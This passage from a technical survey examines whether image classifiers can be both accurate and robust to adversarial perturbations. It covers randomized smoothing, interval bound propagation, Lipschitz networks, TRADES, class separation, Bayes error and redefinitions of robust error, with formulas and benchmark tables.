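where p_A is the probability of the top class and p_B that of the runner-up. The short version, σΦ⁻¹(p), assumes that every vote against the top class goes to one rival. Suppose the top class has 60% of the votes and no other class has more than 10%. At σ = 0.5, the short formula gives a radius of 0.13 and the full one gives 0.38 for the same classifier and the same image. Cohen and colleagues found that most of the remaining votes usually do go to one rival, so the typical loss is smaller. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) recovers some of it on ImageNet with better confidence intervals for the class probabilities, at no additional computing cost. A gain of this kind leaves the classifier untouched, which means that the certified accuracy it adds was missing only because of the proof.

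### Removing the noise first

Denoised smoothing tries to keep noise from harming the base classifier. As *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes it, the method adds Gaussian noise to the picture, removes the noise with a pre-trained diffusion model, and passes the cleaned picture to an existing classifier. A diffusion model is an image generator that has learned to turn noise into pictures step by step, so it is already good at removing noise. The certificate stays valid because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier.

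This lets developers use a strong standard model without retraining it for each noise level. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), for example, uses BEiT-large, which has 88.6% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures. However, the denoiser cannot recover what the noise erased, so it has to fill it in with something plausible. In the same study, extra denoising steps lowered clean accuracy because each step adds its own randomness. Taking five votes instead of one reduced this randomness and raised certified accuracy, but lowered clean accuracy further.

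*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports the MNIST figures below, which show how much the base classifier matters when the noise is fixed at σ = 0.25. Consistency training teaches the base classifier to give the same answer on different noisy copies of a picture.

| Base classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified at ℓ2 radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard randomized smoothing | 96.6% | 69.0% |
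| Diffusion denoiser and existing classifier | 94.2% | 90.2% |
| Consistency training | 99.4% | 96.0% |

Denoising raised certified accuracy by 21 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points. Consistency training raised both, so standard smoothing's losses on MNIST at this radius were mostly avoidable. However, handwritten digits are an easy case because heavy noise rarely makes one digit look like another.

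Smoothing is much weaker against the usual ℓ∞ budget. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, so an ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of at least 1.74 to cover it. None of Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models certified more than 14% of images even at a radius of 1.5, whereas the best adversarially trained model in the previous section keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. An ℓ2 certificate of radius 1.74 is also a much stronger guarantee than the ℓ∞ budget requires, because it covers perturbations outside that budget, such as changing one pixel value from 0 to 1.

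### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) handles ℓ∞ budgets directly. It replaces each pixel value with the range of values that the attacker could give it, and then calculates the range that each unit in the network could take, layer by layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) writes the calculation for a linear layer using the centre μ and half-width r of each range:

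$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r.$$

W and b are the layer's weights and offsets, and |W| is the weights with their minus signs removed. The next step is usually a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. IBP applies it to both ends of the range.

In this example, two pixel values x₁ and x₂ are both 0.5, and the attacker may change each by up to 0.1. One unit computes x₁ − x₂ and another computes x₂ − x₁. Each difference has a centre of 0 and a half-width of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so it ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, and from 0 to 0.2 after the ReLU. The correct class leads its rival by 0.3 minus the sum of the two units' outputs. IBP allows both outputs to be 0.2 at once, which would make the lead −0.1, so it cannot certify the image. But the outputs can't both be positive, because one unit's value is the negative of the other's before the ReLU. Their sum is therefore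 at most 0.2, so the true lead is at least 0.1 and the prediction is safe.

IBP misses this because it ignores the dependence between values, as *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) points out, and it overestimates the ranges more with each layer. IBP therefore gives almost no useful certificates for a normally trained network, so developers have to train the network in a way that lets IBP certify it. Certified training minimises the loss at the worst values inside the calculated ranges, even if no real perturbation could produce them.

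In the example, training could obtain a certificate by multiplying the effect of both units by 0.7. IBP would then guarantee a lead of at least 0.3 − 0.28 = 0.02. The original network was already robust, so the change only makes its robustness provable. It also weakens the network's response to a difference between the two pixels that may help it recognise the object. Researchers call this over-regularisation, meaning that the training penalty pushes the network towards a simpler function than the task needs. Cohen and colleagues cite an extreme case from a related method, in which many weights became exactly zero.

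Convex relaxations such as DeepZ and CROWN give tighter bounds than IBP because they track some of the dependence between units, and they certify more images on a network trained normally. But *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), by Jovanović and colleagues, reports that training with them often produces a network with lower certified accuracy than training with IBP. The comparison includes MNIST networks tested at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) describes IBP as ahead on clean accuracy too.

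Tighter bounds can be better for checking a finished network but worse for training one, because gradient descent changes the weights a little at a time and relies on the loss changing smoothly. Jovanović and colleagues found that the tighter bounds can make the loss jump suddenly, or react sharply to tiny changes in the weights, so training gets stuck at poor solutions. IBP gives a looser bound but a loss that is easier to minimise.

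IBP remains at the core of the leading certified training methods, but most now deliberately calculate ranges that are too narrow to be a valid proof. This reduces over-regularisation during training, but a sound method must then certify the finished network. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing* smooths the loss itself so that training can use tight bounds. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) uses adversarially trained networks to guide the training of certified ones. All of these methods aim to recover accuracy lost in making networks certifiable, and the need for them is evidence that the loss is substantial.

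### Lipschitz networks

A Lipschitz network limits how fast its class scores can change. Its Lipschitz constant L is the largest possible ratio between the change in the scores and the change in the input. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain, a known L turns the margin, the difference between the highest and second-highest scores, into a certified ℓ2 radius:

$$R=\frac{\text{margin}}{L\sqrt2}.$$

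The √2 accounts for an attacker lowering one score while raising the other. If L is 1 and the top two scores are 0.9 and 0.5, the radius is 0.4/√2, or about 0.28. Computing this radius takes one run of the network, compared with 100,000 for Cohen and colleagues' smoothing, and the guarantee doesn't depend on chance.

A large margin does not ensure robustness unless the Lipschitz constant L is also limited. Brau and colleagues compared an ordinary 56-layer network with a Lipschitz network on one CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but changing the image by an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07 was enough to reduce the margin to zero. The Lipschitz network had a certified radius of 0.24.

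Developers usually set L to 1 by building the network from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs. Orthogonal matrices are popular for this because they preserve distances exactly. Requiring such layers rules out some successful designs, including the standard attention layers central to transformers, because the Lipschitz constant of those layers has no upper limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

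The training loss determines how the network balances accuracy against certified radius. A common version subtracts an offset m from the correct class's score before calculating the loss. To certify a radius ε, a typical choice is m = L√2 ε, which is 0.2 for L = 1 and ε = 36/255. If the correct class scores 0.9 and its closest rival 0.8, the prediction is right but the certified radius is only 0.07. Subtracting 0.2 lowers the correct class's score to 0.7, below its rival's, so the loss penalises the prediction as if it were wrong, which pushes training to widen the margin. A second setting, the temperature, controls how long widening the margin continues to reduce the loss. Brau and colleagues report that raising the temperature increases certified accuracy at large radii and lowers clean accuracy more sharply.

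Wider margins conflict with accuracy because the network's scores can't change quickly as the image changes. If two images from different classes are a distance d apart, both margins must shrink to zero between them, so the network cannot certify both at a radius above d/2. This limit applies to every classifier, whatever the method of proof, and how often real classes come that close depends on the data.

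*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports some of the highest accuracies for this family. The network keeps its weight matrices orthogonal throughout training and combines information from neighbouring parts of an image by shifting values between positions, which preserves distances. The table compares two LipNeXt models on CIFAR-10 with AOL, a Lipschitz network from 2022, and an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 from Hou and Liu's experiments. The three radii are about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42.

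| Model | Clean accuracy | Certified at ℓ2 radius 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla WideResNet-28-10 | 95.37% | none | none | none |
| AOL, 136 million parameters | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million, with generated training images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

AOL certifies more images at the largest radius than the smaller LipNeXt does, but its clean accuracy is 13.4 points lower. The larger LipNeXt beats both on every measure, so it improves the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. Its clean accuracy is only 2.7 points below the vanilla network's, although the comparison favours LipNeXt because the vanilla network is much smaller and was trained without generated images. More training data raises certified accuracy considerably. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate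 of about 5 points on CIFAR-10 for each doubling of the training set.

ImageNet remains much harder. Hu and colleagues trained separate two-billion-parameter models for a small and a large radius. The smoothed ResNet-50 from 2019 is a useful comparison because it covers one of the same radii.

| ImageNet model | ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best vanilla model in VanillaBench | none | 91.0% | none |
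| LipNeXt, 2026 | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Smoothed ResNet-50, 2019 | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |

Certificates also depend on correct software. Brau and colleagues describe how a formal check found exploitable errors in the code of GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance. A common way of estimating L approaches the true value from below, so stopping the calculation early makes L too small and every certified radius too large.

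### Separating robustness from the proof

For a certified model f, the gap between a vanilla model's clean accuracy and f's certified accuracy has three parts:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{Vanilla}-\mathrm{Certified}(f)={}&[\mathrm{Vanilla}-\mathrm{Clean}(f)]\\&+[\mathrm{Clean}(f)-\mathrm{Robust}(f)]\\&+[\mathrm{Robust}(f)-\mathrm{Certified}(f)].\end{aligned}$$

Robust(f) − Certified(f) is entirely due to the proof, since it counts images on which the model is robust but has no certificate. Clean(f) − Robust(f) counts images that the model classifies correctly but an attacker can make it misclassify. For the larger LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 at 108/255, the two gaps add up to 36.9 points. Attacking the same model would help separate them, because an attack gives an upper bound on Robust(f).

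Vanilla − Clean(f), the loss of clean accuracy, can have either cause. On ImageNet, the choice of method makes a large difference. At a radius of 1.0, the smoothed ResNet-50 has 16 points more clean accuracy than LipNeXt and about 15 points more certified accuracy. Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 ImageNet pictures, but the resulting uncertainty of about 4 points either way is too small to explain the difference. Robustness at this radius therefore can't require a clean accuracy as low as LipNeXt's 41.0%. LipNeXt is less accurate, but its guarantee is certain and takes one run of the network. Smoothing needs more computation (about 110 seconds per picture in 2019), and its guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

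There is also a theoretical reason to think that the Lipschitz limit itself lowers accuracy only slightly. With two classes, one can replace any classifier's score with the signed distance to its decision boundary. The predictions stay the same, the new score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the certificate equals the true robust radius. Brau and colleagues cite proofs that suitable networks can approximate any such single-score function, though they know of no equivalent proof for networks with many scores. Training may still fail to find such a function, and network size clearly affects accuracy in practice. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

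Adversarial training, which doesn't prove robustness, gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost without certification. In VanillaBench, CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ2 perturbations of 0.5 lost about 4 points of clean accuracy compared with vanilla networks of the same design. In 2019, smoothing lost about 18 points to certify 42% of images at that radius. The larger LipNeXt loses less than 3 points but certifies only 55.8% of images at a slightly smaller radius, so the main drawback of requiring a proof on CIFAR-10 is now that many images go uncertified.

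## Do the data or the definition of robustness force a conflict?

A better classifier might avoid the accuracy losses described in the last two sections. For some simple invented tasks, it can be proved mathematically that no classifier is both highly accurate and highly robust. It is much less clear that photographs resemble those tasks. In the standard image datasets, pictures from different classes differ by several times the usual perturbation budget, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust seems possible. Part of the conflict also comes from the usual definition of robustness, which can require a classifier to give a wrong answer.

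### A task with a provable conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, invented a task with two equally likely labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,1).$$

The strong feature x₁ agrees with the label with probability p, which is at least ½. Each weak feature is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted towards the label by a small amount η.

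Suppose p is 0.95, η is 0.03 and there are 10,000 weak features. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01 and leaves the shift at 0.03, so the average has the same sign as the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier should therefore use the weak features to achieve high clean accuracy.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, here 0.06, can move every weak feature by that amount against the label. This leaves the weak features shifted by 0.03 in the wrong direction, and their average has the right sign only 0.1% of the time. The same budget cannot change the sign of x₁, so a classifier that uses only x₁ has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

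No clever combination of the two sources escapes this. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

The proof needs only two numbers about the classifier. Let A be how often it rejects the label that x₁ and the weak features both point to. Let B be how often it follows x₁ when the two sources disagree. On clean inputs, the weak features come from the distribution for the true label, so the sources agree with probability p. The classifier is wrong if it rejects a shared answer or follows a misleading x₁, which gives

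$$pA+(1-p)B\le\delta.$$

The attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. Wherever x₁ is right, the sources now disagree, and the classifier is right only if it follows x₁. Wherever x₁ is wrong, both sources now point to the wrong label, and the classifier is right only if it rejects both. Its accuracy under this attack is pB + (1 − p)A. Multiplying the first inequality by p/(1 − p) gives

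$$pB+\frac{p^2}{1-p}A\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

Because p is at least ½, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p. The left-hand side is therefore at least as large as the accuracy under attack, which proves the bound.

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.95 × 0.01/0.05, or 19%. The strong feature, x₁, is wrong on 5% of clean inputs, but a classifier with 99% accuracy can be wrong on only 1%. It must therefore predict against x₁ in at least four fifths of the cases where x₁ disagrees with the other features. The attack creates such disagreements on the 95% of inputs where x₁ is right, and the classifier predicts against x₁ just as often there, so it gets at most a fifth of that 95% right. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy is 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the limit is 95%, which the classifier that uses only x₁ reaches.

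The theorem covers every possible classifier, but it assumes a budget of at least 2η and a strong feature that is sometimes wrong. At p = 1 the conflict disappears, because x₁ alone gives 100% clean and robust accuracy. Just below p = 1 the conflict is small, since a classifier that relies on x₁ loses at most 1 − p of clean accuracy. Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 lost 11 points on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. This mechanism could explain the whole loss only if the robust features of those photographs, taken together, indicated the wrong class for more than a tenth of them.

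Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that no classifier can be both accurate and robust on their task because they designed it that way. For real images, the usual counterexample is human vision. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) treats it as proof that accurate, robust classifiers exist, since people supply the labels and aren't affected by small perturbations. But Tsipras and colleagues point out that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle features that people ignore.

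They also looked for the mechanism in real data by training a linear classifier to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight to pixels that barely correlate with the label. Adversarial training gave weight only to pixels whose correlation exceeded a threshold set by the budget, as the theory predicts. The reported accuracies are less convincing, because the adversarially trained classifier scored 70.05% on clean test images and 74.65% on attacked ones, and robust accuracy in the strict sense can't exceed clean accuracy.

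### Non-robust features in photographs

Photographs behave like the invented task only if their fragile features are enough for high accuracy and their robust features are not. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) provide evidence for the first condition. They argue that attacks work because networks learn non-robust features, which people can't make sense of.

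To test this, they made one dataset in which only non-robust features predict the label, and another with only robust features. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), training on the non-robust dataset still gave good classification, and training on the robust dataset gave good robustness without adversarial training. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) attributes much or even all of the high accuracy of networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-9, a dataset derived from ImageNet, to non-robust features.

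In terms of the invented task, this experiment amounts to removing x₁ and finding that the weak features are enough. It doesn't measure p. A network could learn fragile features because they are easy to find, even if robust features would have given the same accuracy. The robust dataset gives only a rough estimate of the accuracy robust features allow, because a trained network had to extract them and may have missed some.

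Later work has questioned how general the result is. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* objects that Ilyas and colleagues measured usefulness only for supervised image classification, where a network learns from labelled pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some successful attacks don't use non-robust features. It calls these "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. The difference matters for the trade-off because, unlike dropping a predictive feature, repairing a blind spot loses no information.

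### Natural error, boundary error and TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the mistakes of a classifier under attack into two kinds:

$$\mathcal R_{\text{rob}}=\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}+\mathcal R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

The natural error is the share of unaltered inputs the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share it gets right but which lie within ε of its decision boundary, so an attacker can push them across. For Hou and Liu's ResNet-18, trained at 8/255, the natural error was about 16% and the boundary error was at least 41%.

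Their example of a conflict is even simpler than that of Tsipras and colleagues. The input is a number between 0 and 1, and the label flips each time the number passes another multiple of ε. If ε is 0.1, numbers below 0.1 are negative, those from 0.1 to 0.2 are positive, and so on. The two classifiers they compare do very differently:

| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
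|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the correct label | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always answers "positive" | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Every number is within ε of an interval with the other label, so an attacker can always change the first classifier's answer. A classifier that ignores its input has the lowest possible robust error.

In this example, however, moving 0.05 to 0.12 changes the true label from negative to positive, so the first classifier is correct to change its answer. The definition still counts this as a failure because it compares the answer at 0.12 with the label at 0.05. This conflict arises only when the attacker's budget is large enough to change an input's true label.

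Zhang and colleagues used the split to design TRADES, a training method that penalises both kinds of error. For two classes, with a score f(x) whose sign gives the prediction, it minimises

$$\mathbb E\Big[\phi\big(f(x)\,y\big)+\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

The function φ is an ordinary training loss, which is small when its argument is large and positive. The first term is therefore small if the network classifies the clean input correctly. The second term compares the network's scores on the clean input and a perturbed one, and is small if they agree strongly. It doesn't use the label. Standard adversarial training compares the perturbed prediction with the label, so it uses a single term to encourage both correct classification and agreement between the clean and perturbed predictions.

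A small λ favours robustness. In the example of alternating intervals, TRADES approaches the fully accurate classifier as λ grows and the constant one as λ shrinks. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for common losses, an expression built from the same two terms limits how far a classifier's robust error can exceed the lowest achievable natural error. Their entry based on TRADES won an adversarial vision contest at NeurIPS 2018.

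Later papers usually set the balance between accuracy and robustness with a weight β, where a larger β favors robustness. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) compared several values of β under ten-step PGD. For Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into broad ones such as "dog" and "bird", the perturbation budget was 0.005, a little over 1/255.

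| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Restricted ImageNet, clean | Restricted ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81% | 0.00% | 93.47% | 7.89% |
| Adversarial | 83.51% | 43.51% | 90.33% | 82.25% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96% | 43.66% | 92.27% | 79.90% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.55% | 46.63% | 90.75% | 82.28% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46% | 48.58% | 88.92% | 82.13% |

On CIFAR-10, every version of TRADES beats standard adversarial training on both clean and robust accuracy. Raising β doesn't always trade one for the other. Going from 1 to 3 on CIFAR-10 improves both, and going from 3 to 6 on Restricted ImageNet loses 1.8 points of clean accuracy with no gain in robust accuracy. Some of these models could therefore improve on one measure without losing on the other, so part of their loss of clean accuracy is avoidable. The best CIFAR-10 result is still 8 points below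 ordinary training in clean accuracy.

### How far apart the classes are

Yang and colleagues argue that the standard datasets don't force a conflict between robustness and accuracy, because images with different labels are far enough apart to avoid one. They call a distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. For each dataset, including SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers, they found the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two training images with different labels, and between a test image and a training image with a different label.

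| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Training distance divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 36 |

All the ratios are above 2, as separation at the usual budget requires. Yang and colleagues first set aside a few faulty images. In SVHN, these were two copies of one picture with conflicting labels and one very noisy picture, out of 73,257 images.

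If the whole distribution is r-separated, a perfect classifier is easy to describe. It measures the distance from the input to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class:

$$g(x)=\arg\min_i\ \mathrm{dist}\big(x,\mathcal X^{(i)}\big).$$

Here 𝒳⁽ⁱ⁾ is the set of all inputs that class i can produce. An unaltered input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so its own class is still the nearest and the answer stays the same. If the gap measured on CIFAR-10 holds for the whole distribution, a perturbation of 0.031 would leave an image within 0.031 of its own class and at least 0.181 from any other, and clean and robust accuracy would both be 100%.

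This doesn't contradict Tsipras and colleagues, because the classes in their task are not separated. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so any combination of weak features can occur with either label. Yang and colleagues argue that their measurements make separation the more realistic assumption for images.

However, the proof needs the whole distribution to be separated, and the measurements cover only samples. A sample can be very misleading, as in the invented task. If we drew 50,000 examples, as many as CIFAR-10 has for training, from the version with 10,000 weak features and a budget of 0.06, the dataset would look safer than any in the table. The ℓ∞ distance between two examples is the largest of 10,000 noisy differences, so even the closest two examples with different labels would almost certainly be more than 4.2 apart, which is 70 times the budget. Yet no classifier with 99% clean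 accuracy on the task can exceed 19% robust accuracy.

The calculation shows that a wide gap between samples doesn't rule out a conflict between robustness and accuracy. If the images in a fixed test set are far enough apart, a function can be both robust and accurate on them just by storing their labels. The calculation doesn't show that CIFAR-10 has such a conflict, because photographs are not independent noise.

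Yang and colleagues similarly concede that their results don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the distribution, and that very similar images from different classes may exist but be too rare to appear in a test set. They infer that a perfect classifier exists for the distribution only by also assuming that the datasets represent it. They also cite estimates, based on optimal transport, that the lowest possible robust error on standard datasets is zero at typical budgets. Those estimates are computed from the same datasets, so they could also miss such rare images.

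The existence of an accurate and robust classifier also doesn't guarantee that it can be learned. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* constructs a family of tasks for which a simple method always learns a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy. Every task in the family also has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, but the paper argues that this doesn't mean anyone could learn that classifier from data. The next section discusses how many examples robust learning needs.

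### Bayes error

If the same picture could reasonably have either of two labels, even the best possible classifier will sometimes be wrong. Statisticians call the lowest achievable error rate the Bayes error. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) uses it to derive an upper bound on robust accuracy. The paper defines robustness strictly, so a classifier is robust at an input only if it labels every nearby example correctly.

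A one-dimensional example shows how the limit works. Negative inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, and positive ones between 0.4 and 1. Both classes are equally common, so an input between 0.4 and 0.6 is as likely to be positive as negative. A classifier that splits the line at 0.5 gets 83.3% of inputs right, and no classifier can do better. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can push the correctly classified inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 across the boundary. Robust accuracy is therefore 66.7%, which is also the highest any classifier can reach.

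The overlap therefore limits both standard and robust accuracy, and the limit on robust accuracy is lower. But the same classifier reaches both limits, so a low limit on robust accuracy is not evidence of a trade-off. In the tasks of Tsipras and of Zhang, by contrast, the most accurate classifier is not the most robust one.

*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) studies a weaker requirement that lets a classifier fail on a small share κ of the perturbations around an input. If κ is 10% and all perturbations are equally likely, the classifier in the example scores 70% instead of 66.7%. This requirement suits random disturbances better than deliberate attacks, because an attacker looks for the few perturbations that make the classifier fail.

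Bayes error is also hard to measure on photographs. A dataset normally gives each picture one label, so researchers have to estimate the share of people who would have chosen another. The separation result of Yang and colleagues assumes that each possible input belongs to only one class, which rules out this ambiguity.

### When the true label changes within the budget

In the example of alternating intervals, the usual definition of robustness requires a model to give the same answer even where the true label changes. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that this also happens with real images. They studied invariance-based examples, the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples, in which the true label changes but the model's answer does not. In one example, altering 20 pixels turned a handwritten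 3 into a 5, but robust models still classified it as a 3.

Let ε\*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true label. If a model is robust at x with a budget above ε\*(x), it must give the wrong label to the altered image, and the usual measure of robust accuracy counts this mistake as correct.

To find such images automatically, Tramèr and colleagues took a test digit, searched the dataset for the nearest digit of another class, and rotated or shifted that digit to bring it closer to the test digit. They then altered the test digit to resemble it as closely as the budget allowed. They also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new label.

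| Attack on MNIST | Share of images that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| Automatic, ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | 26% |
| Automatic, ℓ∞ budget 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, ℓ∞ budget 0.4 | 88% |

One model in the study was mathematically proven to have at least 87% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples at that budget, it gave the original test label 96% of the time, as a robust model should. It agreed with people's labels on only 63% of those examples and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it guarantees agreement with the original label, which is no longer true for many of those images.

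More robust models tended to do worse. On the successful automatically generated examples with a budget of 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time, compared with 16% for a network adversarially trained at 0.3. Even training at budgets below 0.1 made networks more vulnerable than ordinary training did, so using a small budget doesn't fully solve the problem.

A single budget can't suit every change because pixel distances match human perception poorly. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise to the original photograph with the same ℓ2 norm as that replacement. The noise is invisible, so a good classifier should label the noisy image as a goldfinch, but it should change its label for the pineapple image. They proved that constructing a distance that always matches people's labels is as hard as solving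 the classification task.

How much of this applies to the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is uncertain, because an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 is about 13 times as large. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10. The smallest distance between CIFAR-10 classes in Yang's measurements is about 54/255, slightly more than twice that, so the distance between samples overstates how large a change must be to alter what people see. At 8/255 the problem seems smaller but not absent. In the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues, most labellers shared the network's wrong answer on nearly 3% of the test set.

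These errors need not reduce clean accuracy. A model can be robust beyond the point where the true label changes and still do well on ordinary test images. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to datasets being too tidy. MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, so even an unlimited supply might never include the altered digits from their experiment. A dataset can then contain "overly robust" features, which predict its labels and resist large perturbations but don't determine what people see. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well in MNIST, but would not for digits in general.

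An overly large budget can therefore produce a model that scores well on both measures but still misjudges altered images. Tramèr and colleagues tried to prevent this by training on small rotations and shifts as well as perturbations. The resulting models agreed with people more often, but those trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

### Redefining the robust error

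Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, accept that the most likely label should stay constant within the budget. They object to a stronger demand that comes with adversarial training, that the probabilities of all the labels stay constant too. Let p(y|x) be the true probabilities and q(y|x) the network's. KL divergence, written KL, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero if they match. The usual robust error and their replacement, the self-consistent robust error or SCORE, are

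$$R_{\text{usual}}=\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,q(y|x')\big)\Big],$$

$$R_{\text{SCORE}}=\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x')\,\|\,q(y|x')\big)\Big].$$

In both SCORE and the usual error, x′ ranges over the inputs within the budget around x. The only difference is that SCORE compares the network's answer at x′ with the truth at x′, while the usual error compares it with the truth at x.

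Suppose 90% of people would call a picture a cat, and 70% would call a slightly blurrier version within the budget a cat. A network that reports exactly these probabilities has a usual error of about 0.12 for that pair and a SCORE error of 0. To reduce the usual error, it would have to overstate the probability of a cat for the blurrier picture or understate it for the clearer one. Pang and colleagues regard this pressure towards over-smooth predictions as one essential cause of the trade-off. Under SCORE, the network with the true probabilities is optimal for both accuracy and robustness.

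Training can't minimise SCORE directly, because nobody knows the true probabilities at every perturbed image. Pang and colleagues proved that, if a proper distance measure replaces KL divergence,

$$|R_{\text{usual}}-C|\le R_{\text{SCORE}}\le R_{\text{usual}}+C,$$

where C is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. Reducing the usual error at first reduces the upper limit on SCORE. Once the usual error falls below C, reducing it further raises the lower limit. In their one-dimensional demonstration, C was about 0.12, and SCORE began to rise after about 100 training steps, when the usual error had reached that value.

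In practice, they replaced KL divergence with squared error in existing training methods. On CIFAR-10, using TRADES and a ResNet-18, this change and a cap on the loss raised clean accuracy from 81.47% to 83.75% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.14% to 49.57%. With a WideResNet-28-10 and a million generated images, they reached 88.61% clean and 61.04% under attack, compared with 85.97% and 60.73% for the earlier method they built on. Some of this second gain came from also lowering β, since squared error with β = 6 gave a clean accuracy of only 86.64%.

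Even an accuracy of 88.61% is almost 7 points below that of Hou and Liu's vanilla network of the same design, so the better-chosen loss recovers less than half of the missing accuracy. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a trade-off remains in practice and attribute it to limited training data.

Their reconciliation also assumes that the most likely label never changes within the budget, which is false in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. After the attack, the weak features look just as they would for the opposite label, and that label is more probable given the altered input. Under SCORE, the most accurate classifier therefore counts as free of error, which removes the conflict by definition. Whether this solves the problem depends on what determines the label. A stop sign is still a stop sign after someone alters a photograph of it, so a model that classifies the altered photograph as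 a speed limit sign is wrong, even if the pixels are now typical of speed limit signs.

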